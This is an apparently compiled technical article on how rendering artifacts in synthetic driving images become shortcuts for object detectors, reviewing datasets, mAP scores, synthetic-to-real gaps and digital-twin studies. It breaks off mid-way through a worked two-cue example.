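# Rendering artifacts as shortcuts in detectors trained on synthetic driving data

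## Detectors, rendered driving scenes and shortcuts

A self-driving car finds other road users with a detector, a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in a camera image (or other sensor data) and names the class of each. The network learns from examples, usually many thousands of images already labeled with the correct boxes. Drawing those boxes by hand is slow, so developers often take their images from video games, driving simulators or programs that generate street scenes. These images are made by a renderer, software that turns a 3D description of a scene into an image. The description includes the position of every car, so the boxes can be computed automatically. But the renderer also leaves artifacts in the images, and a detector can learn to recognize those instead of the cars.

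The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a company that wanted a roadside detector for its self-driving car. Real labelled images were expensive, so the company added synthetic ones from a game engine to its training data. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to rely on it.

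The company story in *Dive into Deep Learning* is a teaching example, not a case report. It begins "Say a company wanted" and gives no firm, date or measurement. An older edition of the chapter, titled *Environment*, has "A company wanted" and doesn't name the company either. In both editions, the next paragraph is the tale of a US Army classifier that seemed to find tanks in a forest but had learned which photographs had shadows. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a story of this kind "the tank legend" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

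The test images in the story came from the same renderer as the training images, so the test could not expose the detector's reliance on rendering artifacts. This is a safety risk because a detector can score high on such a test and still miss pedestrians and vehicles on a real road.

### What a detector puts out, and how to score it

*Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues, 2023) uses YOLOv3, a fairly typical detector. Its input is a 416 by 416 pixel image. The backbone, which has 52 convolutional layers, extracts features, meaning numbers that indicate where the image has an edge, a patch of texture or, in deeper layers, something like a wheel. The layers after it, called the head, divide the image into three grids, from coarse to fine. For each grid cell, the head predicts a box, a score for whether the box holds any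 object, and a score for each class. Several cells usually predict boxes for the same car, so a last step keeps the most confident box and removes its near-duplicates.

Developers rarely train a backbone from scratch. Ljungqvist and colleagues started with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When developers then train on synthetic images, they can update the backbone too, or freeze it and train only the head.

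Whether a predicted box counts as correct depends on its overlap with the true box. This is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 100 pixels square and a prediction of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. The prediction passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.7, which *Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues, 2016) gives as the usual threshold for cars in KITTI, a real driving dataset.

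Average precision (AP) then summarizes the whole list of boxes in one number. Suppose a test set contains four real cars and a detector returns five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and AP uses its value each time a new car is found, which here gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The missed fourth car counts as zero, so the average is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. A missed car lowers AP, and so does a false alarm ranked above a correct box, but the wrong box at the end of the list has no effect. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision values.

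Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes, and the figure after the @ sign is the IoU threshold, which greatly affects the score. In *Synscapes*, Wrenninge and Unger (2018) trained and tested one detector on KITTI and got 0.716 at mAP@0.5, 0.484 at mAP@0.75, and 0.456 averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Some papers report mAP on a scale from 0 to 100. KITTI results are also split into three difficulty levels. "Easy" covers fully visible objects at least 40 pixels tall, while "Moderate" and "Hard" include objects down to 25 pixels tall and allow progressively more of the object to be hidden or cut off by the image edge.

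### Why developers render their data

Researchers usually train detectors on rendered scenes because real images are expensive to label. *Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016) reports that a person needs about 90 minutes to label every pixel of one image in Cityscapes, a real dataset of European streets. Richter and colleagues labelled 25,000 images from the game Grand Theft Auto V in 49 hours, about seven seconds each, by intercepting the commands that the game sends to the graphics card. Detectors need only boxes, which are quicker to draw than pixel labels, so the saving per image is smaller, but the box pipeline of Johnson-Roberson and colleagues needs no human labeller.

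One reason to train on rendered scenes is that some events are too rare or too dangerous to film. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in the paper that introduced the open driving simulator CARLA, give the example of a child running onto the road ahead of the car. Another reason is privacy law. Ljungqvist and colleagues write that collecting street images within the rules is getting harder, and a rendered pedestrian has no identity to protect.

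Wrenninge and Unger think control is a better argument for synthetic data than low cost, and that talk of cost obscures it. Whoever generates the scenes decides how many cyclists appear, how low the sun stands and how wide the road is, and can vary each independently, whereas in recorded traffic these factors are correlated.

### How a renderer makes a frame

Rendering starts with the geometry of the scene, in which every car, kerb and pedestrian is a mesh, a shell of small flat polygons. Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose lightweight models, which leave out small detail, to keep CARLA fast, and its first release had 16 vehicle models and 50 pedestrian models. Real-time engines also swap in cruder meshes for distant objects as the camera moves. Richter, Hayder and Koltun (2017), in *Playing for Benchmarks*, had to allow for these swaps when they tracked objects in Grand Theft Auto V from frame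 to frame.

The engine then wraps the meshes in textures, image files that set the colour of a surface and how it reflects light. One file can serve many surfaces. Richter and colleagues note that in Grand Theft Auto V the same texture may appear on a car and on a truck. Dirt and wear can therefore repeat exactly, unlike on a real street. CARLA's designers reduced the repetition somewhat by giving each new vehicle a random paint from a set for its model and each pedestrian an outfit from a fixed wardrobe.

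Game engines commonly use deferred shading, which first stores each pixel's depth, surface direction and reflectance in intermediate images and then computes the light from those. This avoids computing light for surfaces hidden behind other objects. Game engines simplify mostly the indirect light. On a real street, much of the light on a car has already bounced off the road or a building, and fast engines approximate that light or leave it out. CARLA (2024) described the Lumen system, which models light reflected between objects, as one gain from moving the simulator to Unreal Engine 5. The move came with version 0.10.0 in December 2024, as announced in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024). Path tracing is slower and simulates many light paths per pixel, including light that passes from surface to surface. Film studios use it, and Wrenninge and Unger used it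 to render the Synscapes dataset.

Dataset builders disagree about how realistic games look. Richter and colleagues praised the high fidelity of materials and light in modern games. Wrenninge and Unger, who were offering a competing product, called the rendering in Grand Theft Auto V "non-photorealistic". Both descriptions can be fair, since a picture that convinces a player may still differ from a photograph in ways that a network picks up.

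Next, the engine projects the scene onto a flat grid of pixels, as an ideal pinhole camera would. This omits the blur, distortion and stray light of a real lens. Wrenninge and Unger restored some of these effects by modelling how light scatters in the optics, and also simulated the sensor's readout noise.

Most engines retouch the finished picture instead, which takes less computation. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists darker image borders, grain, a glow around bright lights, automatic exposure, lens flare and depth of field. Such post-processing imitates a lens and a sensor without simulating the physics of either. Somebody also has to choose the settings, and colour fringing, a common fault of real lenses, is off by default in CARLA. In the newer Unreal Engine 5 version, users can save a whole look as a preset, according to CARLA's *Camera post-process presets*, and a dataset from a single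 preset would have the same grain and colour balance throughout. Some effects can also conflict with the labels. Richter and colleagues skipped the camera distortion in Grand Theft Auto V because it would have moved the pixels away from their labels.

Bounding boxes are added last. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), CARLA supplies them directly in 2D and 3D, along with a class for every pixel. Getting them from a commercial game takes more work. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues started from the loose boxes that Grand Theft Auto V keeps around nearby objects and tightened them with the stencil buffer, a hidden image in which the game stores the class of each pixel. Overlapping cars merge into one region in this buffer, so they used the depth of each pixel to separate them. Finally, they added boxes for cars too far away for the game's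 physics engine to track.

Automatic labels come from the engine's records, which differ from what a person could see in the image. Ljungqvist and colleagues found labels in their game data for people inside vehicles and for objects too distant to make out, and removed every box with an area under 100 pixels. They also had to discard the labels on the hood of the player's own car.

In September 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced support for Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that changes the buildings, vehicles, weather or light in the simulator's output to fit a text prompt. Cosmos Transfer1 is a learned renderer, a neural network that produces or restyles driving images. Other learned renderers reconstruct a recorded street as a neural scene, translate images from one style to another, or generate video.

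### The datasets

The same few datasets recur in research on this problem, and several of them come from Grand Theft Auto V. This makes the name "GTAV" ambiguous, since some authors use it for the 2016 images and others for the much larger 2017 set.

| Name | Type | Contents | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim10k, Sim50k, Sim200k | Rendered (Grand Theft Auto V) | 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 images with car boxes | Johnson-Roberson and colleagues |
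| GTAV, 2016 | Rendered (Grand Theft Auto V) | 25,000 images with pixel labels | Richter and colleagues |
| GTAV, 2017 | Rendered (Grand Theft Auto V) | 254,064 video frames, including night, rain and snow | Richter and colleagues |
| Virtual KITTI | Rendered | Copy of parts of KITTI, without people | Wrenninge and Unger; Ljungqvist and colleagues |
| Synscapes | Rendered (path tracing) | 25,000 images, each of a different scene | Wrenninge and Unger |
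| CARLA | Simulator | No fixed set; users render their own | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| KITTI | Real | 7,481 labelled images, one town, fair weather | Johnson-Roberson and colleagues; Richter and colleagues |
| Cityscapes | Real | 5,000 finely labelled images, 50 cities, fair weather by day | Richter and colleagues |
| BDD100K | Real | 100,000 images from 50,000 rides, varied weather and hours | Ljungqvist and colleagues |

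The dataset sizes are not directly comparable. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues judged that a detector learns less from one rendered image than from one real image, because light, colour and texture vary less in the game than outdoors. Class lists also differ, and Ljungqvist and colleagues had to reduce the 32 classes of the 2017 game set and the 10 of BDD100K to a common five. Wrenninge and Unger point to clear differences between two real datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, in contrast, brightness range and number of cars.

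### Artifacts, shortcuts and gaps

Rendering artifacts, such as the single roadside texture, are regularities in the data that come from the renderer or from compositing a rendered object into a photograph, not from the scene depicted.

A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When position no longer predicted the label, its accuracy fell to chance, though the shapes had not changed.

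Many rendering artifacts never become shortcuts. If every part of every image lacks sensor noise, a detector cannot use the lack of noise to tell a car from the road, although it may be badly prepared for noisy real images. But if a developer pastes clean rendered cars into noisy photographs, the detector can use their smoothness to find them.

Either way, the result can be a synthetic-to-real gap, the loss in performance on real data from training on synthetic data instead of real data from the target domain. Researchers divide it into an appearance gap, which concerns how things look, and a content gap, which concerns which things occur, where and how often. Virtual KITTI removes much of the content gap by placing buildings and vehicles as in the real recordings. But it contains no people, and better lighting would not teach a detector to find them because it reduces only the appearance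 gap.

When training data has the wrong mix of examples, statisticians often give more weight to those that are more common in deployment than in training. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that this works only if every input that can occur in deployment also had some chance of occurring in training. Extra weight on rainy scenes may help if the training set has too few of them, but reweighting can't add the variety of real asphalt if the renderer has only one asphalt texture.

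The gap between real and rendered images also complicates simulated tests of detectors trained on real data. Wrenninge and Unger note that when such a detector misses a simulated pedestrian, it is hard to know whether it would have missed the same person on a real street or whether the rendering caused the miss.

Developers try to narrow the gap in several ways. Domain randomization varies textures, light, pose and other scene settings widely, often unrealistically, so that none of them predicts the label. More faithful rendering, by path tracing or with a learned renderer, aims to reduce the artifacts themselves. Developers can also train on real images, either together with synthetic data (co-training) or after it (fine-tuning). In co-training, a network may be able to distinguish real from synthetic examples by their pixels.

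## How large the gap is and how much of it rendering explains

A detector trained on game images can score less than a third as high on real road images as one trained on real images. Ljungqvist and colleagues trained YOLOv3 in three ways: on real images from BDD100K, on the 2017 Grand Theft Auto V dataset, and on the same game images with the backbone frozen. They trained on 60% of each dataset, about 48,000 real and 80,000 game images, and tested every detector on held-out images from both. The scores below are mAP@0.5 over five classes.

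| Training data | Score on BDD100K | Score on game images |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Game, all layers trained | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Game, backbone frozen | 0.12 | 0.89 |

Ljungqvist and colleagues repeated each training from a different random starting point, and no score moved by more than 0.01.

The synthetic-to-real gap is 0.31, the difference between scores of 0.43 and 0.12 on the same real images. The fall from 0.89 in the game to 0.12 on real roads is a less reliable measure because the two test sets may not be equally hard.

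The detector trained on real images did as well in the game as on real roads, while the game-trained detectors did far worse outside the game. One likely reason is that the streets in BDD100K vary so much that they probably cover much of what a game can draw. The game shows one fictional city with a limited stock of vehicles and textures. Still, the real-trained detector scored only 0.44 on game images, about half of the 0.89 that training on game images gave. A detector learns something from game images that helps on other game images and can't be learned from real ones. The obvious candidates are repeated car models and textures.

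The 0.89 may also be too high. The game images are frames from video sequences, and neighbouring frames can be almost identical. Ljungqvist and colleagues split the images 60/20/20 but don't say whether they kept each sequence in one part. If they didn't, the test set contained near-duplicates of training images. That would inflate the 0.89 but not the gap of 0.31, because the real test images have no near-duplicates in the game.

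### Where the two detectors differ inside

To see which layers the training data had changed, Ljungqvist and colleagues fed the same 200 real images through pairs of detectors and compared the outputs layer by layer. Their measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be the outputs of one layer in the two networks, with one row per image and every column shifted to average zero. Then

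CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if images with similar outputs in one network also have similar outputs in the other, and near 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

CKA between the real-trained and game-trained detectors stayed above 0.9 in the first 13 layers. It fell below 0.35 in layers 62 to 85, and to between 0.05 and 0.2 in the layers that output the boxes. It averaged about 0.7 in the backbone and 0.3 in the head. The heads of the two game-trained detectors were more similar to each other, with a CKA of 0.61 to 0.65.

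In their 2026 review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues connect this pattern to shortcuts. They suggest that a few real images may help so much because they correct how the later layers combine cues, while the low-level features can stay as they are. The measurements are consistent with that idea but don't establish it. All the detectors started from the same ImageNet backbone, which accounts for some of the similarity between their early layers. Ljungqvist and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why the first 13 layers were more alike than the rest of the backbone. But they had no second real dataset, and the heads of two detectors trained on different real datasets might differ just as much.

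The layer analysis also has technical limits. Ljungqvist and colleagues trained on images of 416 by 416 pixels but compared layers at 32 by 32, because the full comparison did not fit in memory. At the smaller size, the feature maps in layers 62 to 85 are a single cell, though inputs of 64 and 128 pixels gave similar results. The study covered one architecture and one pair of datasets. Middling CKA values are hard to interpret because, in an earlier experiment they cite, the first layer of a trained network scored about 0.8 against an untrained one.

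The detector with a frozen backbone, pretrained on photographs, lost as much performance on real roads as the one with all layers trained. Training only the head on game images was enough to produce the whole gap.

### When game images did better than real ones

*Driving in the Matrix* seems to show the opposite. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, on either game images or Cityscapes. They tested it on all the labelled KITTI images. The scores are average precision (AP) for cars at an overlap of 0.7.

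| Training data | Images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim10k | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Sim50k | 50,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Sim200k | 200,000 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Cityscapes | 2,975 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Detectors trained on 50,000 or more game images scored higher at every difficulty level than the one trained on real street images from Cityscapes. But Sim50k has about 17 times as many images as the Cityscapes training set, and the detector trained on Sim10k, which has more than three times as many, scored lower than the Cityscapes detector. So the experiment shows only that a detector trained on many game images can outperform one trained on far fewer real images.

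The boxes also differed. Cityscapes supplies pixel labels, so Johnson-Roberson and colleagues drew the smallest box around each "coarse" car outline, whereas they had tightened the game boxes with the engine's buffers. This matters because a detection needs an overlap (IoU) of 0.7 to count. If a car fills a box of 100 by 50 pixels, and the detector has learned from outlines that stop a tenth of the width and height short on each side, it will predict a box of 80 by 40. The IoU is then 0.64, which would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but is a miss at 0.7. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues report no scores at a looser threshold, so it is unknown how much of the difference in scores comes from box quality.

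The game images also had a similar number of cars per frame to KITTI, and the cars appeared over a much wider part of the image than in Cityscapes. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues think both may have helped.

### Why the comparison needs a second real dataset

The Cityscapes detector in that experiment was also at a disadvantage, because it was tested on a different dataset, KITTI. A change of city, camera and labelling rules lowers a detector's score even when no renderer is involved. If a study compares synthetic training only with training on the target dataset, all of that loss is attributed to the synthetic data. Separating the two effects also requires a real-to-real baseline, meaning a detector trained on a different real dataset and tested on the same target.

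*Structured Domain Randomization* (Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues, 2018) reports a gap between two real datasets. A Faster R-CNN trained on 70,000 real images from BDD100K and tested on 1,500 KITTI images got 59.7 AP on Easy, 54.3 on Moderate and 45.6 on Hard at an overlap of 0.7. The same detector trained on 6,000 other KITTI images got 85.1, 88.3 and 88.8, which is 25, 34 and 43 points higher. The KITTI-trained scores may be somewhat inflated, because Prakash and colleagues picked the test images at random from the same pool as the training images.

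In Johnson-Roberson and colleagues' experiment, a detector trained on Sim200k scored 68, 53 and 42 on the same scale, about as well overall as one trained on 70,000 real images from BDD100K. The two experiments used different backbones and different selections of KITTI images, so a gap of a few points between them means little.

Recent results support the same conclusion. *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one detector, Deformable DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, for both kinds of transfer and reports scores for cars separately. The last column below shows how much the score drops when the detector is trained on a dataset other than the target.

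| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score if trained on the target | Loss | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim10k (game) | Cityscapes | 48.9 | 75.9 | 27.0 | Cai and colleagues |
| Cityscapes (real) | BDD100K | 58.2 | 87.9 | 29.7 | Cai and colleagues |
| BDD100K (real) | KITTI, Moderate | 54.3 | 88.3 | 34.0 | Prakash and colleagues |
| Game, 2017 (five classes) | BDD100K | 12 | 43 | 31 | Ljungqvist and colleagues |

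For cars, detection performance dropped about as much between a game and real streets as it did between one set of real streets and another. The target datasets differ, so the rows can't simply be subtracted.

In *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026), VCR, Gopal and colleagues trained three sizes of the detector YOLOv10 on either Sim10k, which consists of video game images, or KITTI, which consists of real ones, and tested them all on cars in Cityscapes. From the smallest detector to the largest, those trained on Sim10k reached 51.2, 53.5 and 56.5 AP, and those trained on KITTI reached 37.4, 40.3 and 45.0. KITTI has nearly as many images as Sim10k, but they come from one town in fair weather.

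These comparisons show that a large synthetic-to-real gap is not, by itself, evidence of rendering artifacts. But they all test only on cars, which are rigid and carefully rendered in games. Game data might do worse in a comparison on pedestrians.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Sim10k to Cityscapes is a standard benchmark for this problem, usually scored by AP for cars at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The best current scores come from adaptation, in which the detector continues to train on real images without labels. In a common method, a "teacher" copy of the detector draws boxes on these images, a "student" copy learns to reproduce the boxes on distorted versions, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

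Many recent entries add a vision foundation model, a large network pretrained on a very broad set of images. Cai and colleagues raised their detector's score from 48.9 to 61.4 by adding features from one such model, DINOv2, which closed a little under half of the gap to the 75.9 reached with labelled Cityscapes images. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) also relies on foundation models, and VCR and colleagues list its score as 67.4. Their own method uses no foundation model, and adapting the largest YOLOv10 with it raised the score from 56.5 to 71.2. No adapted detector here matched the 75.9, though that figure comes from a different architecture.

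*Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) tests a simpler use of these models, with DINOv2 frozen and only a detection head trained on top. The head learns only from the labelled training dataset, and its predicted boxes serve as labels for the unlabelled images. This worked better than the standard teacher, particularly when the target was BDD100K. Ljungqvist and colleagues saw no such benefit from a frozen ImageNet backbone, so freezing probably helps only if the frozen features are good enough.

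Large backbones do not close the gap between real datasets either. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports 48.6 mAP with a large version of DINOv2 when going from Cityscapes to daytime images in BDD100K. A detector trained on BDD100K itself reached 66.2 in tests by Cai and colleagues.

With less common sensors, detectors trained on synthetic data can still fail almost completely on real data. *UnrealEvent* (2026) concerns event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. A detector trained only on data from Unreal Engine got an AP of 0.074 for vehicles and 0.059 for pedestrians on real recordings, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Training from scratch on a small real dataset gave an average AP of 0.501 over the two classes.

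### Separating appearance from content

These scores don't separate the loss due to the appearance gap from the loss due to the content gap. The cleanest way to measure each is to photograph a scene, render an exact copy of it (a digital twin), and train on each version. Because the content is the same, any difference in the results comes from the pixels or the labels.

Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, photographed and rendered household objects such as a mug, a drill and a cracker box under the same conditions. They put each object on a table, marked the positions of the table and lamps on the floor, and took about 100 phone photographs per object. They scanned the room and its light, and rendered 1,000 images per object. Their detector was a Faster R-CNN pretrained on COCO, a large set of labelled photographs of everyday scenes.

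The detector scored 81.9 mAP on the photographs when trained on renders and 87.6 when trained on photographs, averaged over loose and strict overlap thresholds. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute the 5.7-point difference to the accuracy of the boxes. The render-trained detector's score of 99.4 at an overlap of 0.5 supports this explanation, since it means the detector found and correctly classified nearly every object. With matched content and careful rendering, almost no appearance gap remained at that threshold.

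They then added faults to the 3D models, one at a time, and trained ten detectors on each version. Heavy noise in the shape of the mesh lowered the score from 81.9 to 65.7, blurred textures lowered it to about 70, and light from the wrong room baked into the textures lowered it to 72.9. Holes in the mesh lowered it by two or three points. Dimming the light to a tenth lowered it by less than one, perhaps because networks rescale brightness internally. The effect varied widely between objects. With heavy mesh noise, the score for a pitcher fell from 90 to 5, mostly because the detector misclassified it as a coffee container of similar shape and colour.

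Detectors trained on the clean renders did much worse on photographs the renders had not been built to match. They scored 67.2 on single objects in other real settings and 37.8 on cluttered scenes with several objects hiding one another. Some of that drop is due to the images being harder, but Sudhakar and colleagues give no score for photograph-trained detectors on these sets that would show how much. Heavy mesh noise lowered the score by 16 points on the matched photographs and by 47 in the other real settings. So the appearance gap and the content gap don't simply add up, and a flaw that looks tolerable in a matched test can be serious elsewhere.

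A second twin study shows that the appearance gap can also be very large. In *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data*, Vanherle, Moonen and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of industrial metal parts that includes real images, exact rendered copies, and versions with random light, random poses or both. They kept all images of a scene in the same part of the split, so related frames did not appear in both training and test data. A network trained from scratch on the exact copies did worse than one trained on any other set and largely failed on real images. Training on the real set gave the best result, though it had the same scenes, the same light and about the same number of images as the exact copies, and differed from them in its pixels.

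Vanherle and colleagues then started from weights pretrained on COCO, and the exact copy became the best of the synthetic sets, although it had about 2,000 images and the largest randomized set had 78,000. They explain that the pretrained weights already contain low-level features suited to real photographs, so the network doesn't have to learn them from rendered metal. Nearly all driving detectors start from pretrained weights, so the second result is more relevant to them.

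Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales each feature by averages collected during training. VCR and colleagues recomputed these averages on unlabelled target images, which mainly corrects overall shifts in image statistics. The score rose by only 1.7 points for Sim10k to Cityscapes, from 52.5 to 54.2, and by 4.9 points for KITTI to Cityscapes. If Sim10k's game images differed from Cityscapes mainly in overall colour or contrast, the first gain should have been larger.

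A street is much harder to copy exactly than a table. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) lists two attempts that copy less than Virtual KITTI does. The nuCarla dataset copies only the sensor layout and data format of the real dataset nuScenes. DIVA-Sim rebuilds the road network of nuScenes recordings and replays the vehicles' paths.

Even a digital twin of one fixed place can differ from it in basic ways. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines simulated roadside lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Four differences determined the score: the twin had no walking pedestrians, its scans had over four times as many points as the test data, its objects were too small with boxes drawn too tightly, and the coordinates of one site were shifted. Missing pedestrians belong to the content gap, and point density is the lidar counterpart of appearance. The tight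 boxes and shifted coordinates are mismatches in conventions, which belong to neither category. They also lower the score, but a developer can fix them without improving the renderer.

### Testing a detector in simulation

A rendered copy of a real scene can also serve as a test set. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) tested two sizes of the detector YOLOv8 on five KITTI scenes and their rendered copies in Virtual KITTI 2. They used models pretrained on COCO photographs and did not train them further. They counted a box as correct at an overlap of only 0.25, since they cared more about finding vehicles than placing boxes exactly.

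The larger detector averaged 0.68 over the five scenes on real images and 0.65 on the copies. This agrees with Ljungqvist and colleagues' finding that a detector trained on real images copes well with rendered ones. The easiest and hardest scenes were also the same in both versions. But results from single scenes could be misleading, as in a crowded urban scene where the score was 0.75 on real images and 0.63 on simulated ones.

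Labels explain part of that difference. In the real version of this scene, human labellers had skipped many half-hidden cars, so correct detections of those cars counted as false alarms. The detector had 3,028 false alarms in the real scene and 913 in the copy. The renderer had labelled even cars that a person could hardly see, and the detector missed 1,681 objects in the copy, against 345 in the real scene. Fokkinga and colleagues had already removed boxes narrower or lower than 15 pixels to reduce this mismatch. They also found cars missing from the copy of another scene.

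They then built their own simulation of an intersection in Eindhoven that they had real video of from a fixed camera. The scores below are for the larger detector.

| Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Daylight, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

In the real video, darkness alone and rain alone did little harm, but together they lowered the score by 0.18. In the simulation, darkness alone lowered it by 0.17 and rain made no further difference. The simulated score for rainy nights is about right, but the drop comes from darkness alone rather than from the combination. The real figures come from only 60 labelled frames per condition. The simulation also contained a larger share of trucks, which the detector often missed or misclassified as cars.

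Fokkinga and colleagues looked for a check that needs no labelled real images, such as whether the detector's confidence changes with distance in the same way in both versions. Most of these patterns differed significantly, even where the scores were close, so the researchers can't yet certify a simulation without real data. They see more promise in stress tests, which increase blur, darkness or rain until the detector fails, and in using simulation to choose the conditions in which to collect real images. At the Eindhoven intersection, choosing conditions this way would have led a team to film dry nights, although the real detector lost only 0.03 then.

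## How a rendering artifact becomes a shortcut

A rendering artifact becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training images, is easy for a network to learn, and doesn't predict the label on real roads. The single roadside texture in the *Dive into Deep Learning* story meets all three conditions. It appeared on every roadside in the game, a network can learn a simple texture in its early layers, and real roadsides don't have it. Rendered wheels meet only the first two. They may be rounder and cleaner than real ones, but real cars have wheels too, so a detector can validly rely on them.

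Researchers still lack an agreed formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). The paper proposes one for two-class problems, in which a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature. It compares the two features on conflicting samples, where they point to different classes. A sharp border would be a shortcut relative to shape if the model wrongly relies on the border when the two conflict.

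### Why networks pick the easy cue

A network can usually fit its training data in several ways. In the toy example with stars and moons, the network learned position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shape or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would also have worked on similar images. A convolutional network could not have used position, because its filters treat all parts of an image alike, but convolutional networks tend to rely on texture. Standard ones classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

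Geirhos and colleagues also attribute shortcuts to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, because it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested when networks prefer an easy cue to a more reliable one. They distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. Their first datasets had 3,200 training examples and two cues. One cue was right 90% of the time, and the other was right less often but was amplified to give a stronger input signal. With enough amplification, networks preferred the less reliable cue. Deeper networks leaned towards it more, while purely linear ones were close to the statistical optimum. In a second experiment, the cues were the colours of a circle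 and a square in the same image, and the image classifier ResNet-18 favoured the colour of the larger shape even when that colour was less predictive. By that measure, a texture that covers a whole car is a highly available cue.

More data from the same renderer is unlikely to help, since the new images have the same artifacts. In *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a YOLOv8 detector for industrial parts trained on 5,000 rendered images scored 0.152 mAP on 900 real ones, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. With 50,000 rendered images, it scored 0.129.

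### Marks on the object and marks on the whole image

An artifact can predict the label only if it differs between the labeled objects and the rest of the image. If rendered cars have sharper borders than anything else in the picture, or if one glossy material occurs only on cars, a network can find the cars by detecting the artifact. An artifact that covers the whole image, such as missing noise, doesn't help the network locate them.

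A missing effect can become a shortcut when it is missing only from the objects a detector must find. *Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision* (2017) describes a method for placing rendered cars into real street photographs. The rendered cars lacked motion blur, lens blur and colour fringing. These effects would be missing everywhere in a fully rendered street, but in the composites they were missing only from the inserted cars, so the team added a post-processing step to imitate them.

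An artifact that covers the whole image harms a detector in a different way. During training, each layer of a network adjusts to the range of values it receives, and noise or blur changes that range throughout the network. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, found that a ResNet-50 classifier correctly labeled 39.2% of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. When they recomputed the batch normalization statistics on the corrupted images, without using labels or changing any learned weights, accuracy rose to 50.7%. The same correction did not improve accuracy for classifiers pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

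Such a correction would probably do little against a shortcut, because it leaves the weights that favour the cue unchanged. But the small gain VCR and colleagues got from it with their game-trained detector doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the rest of the loss.

Image-wide changes also hurt detectors. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that RT-DETR and three generations of YOLO all lost mAP steadily as the corruption of COCO photographs became heavier. The corruption wasn't tied to any particular class, so the loss can be explained without a shortcut.

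An artifact that is uniform within each image can still become a shortcut if it varies between images along with their contents. If a simulator adds heavy grain to its night scenes, and those scenes contain few pedestrians, grain predicts that no pedestrian is present. Mixing rendered and real images can have the same effect, as *From Fake to Real* (2023) argues for image classification. If a developer adds rendered images mainly to get more cyclists, any difference between rendered and real pixels becomes a clue that a cyclist is present.

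### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a detector must decide whether an image region contains a car or only background, and half of the regions contain cars. It has two cues. The shape cue is right 90% of the time in both rendered and real images. The renderer cue, such as a sharp border, is right 99% of the time in rendered images and 50% of the time in real ones. The cues err independently given the true label.

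The best classifier for the rendered images adds up the evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "car" divided by the probability of "background". Because the classes are balanced, the starting value is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. A cue that is right with probability p adds ln(p/(1 − p)) if it points to a car and subtracts the same amount if it points to background. With s for the direction of the shape cue and r for that of the renderer cue, each either +1 or −1,

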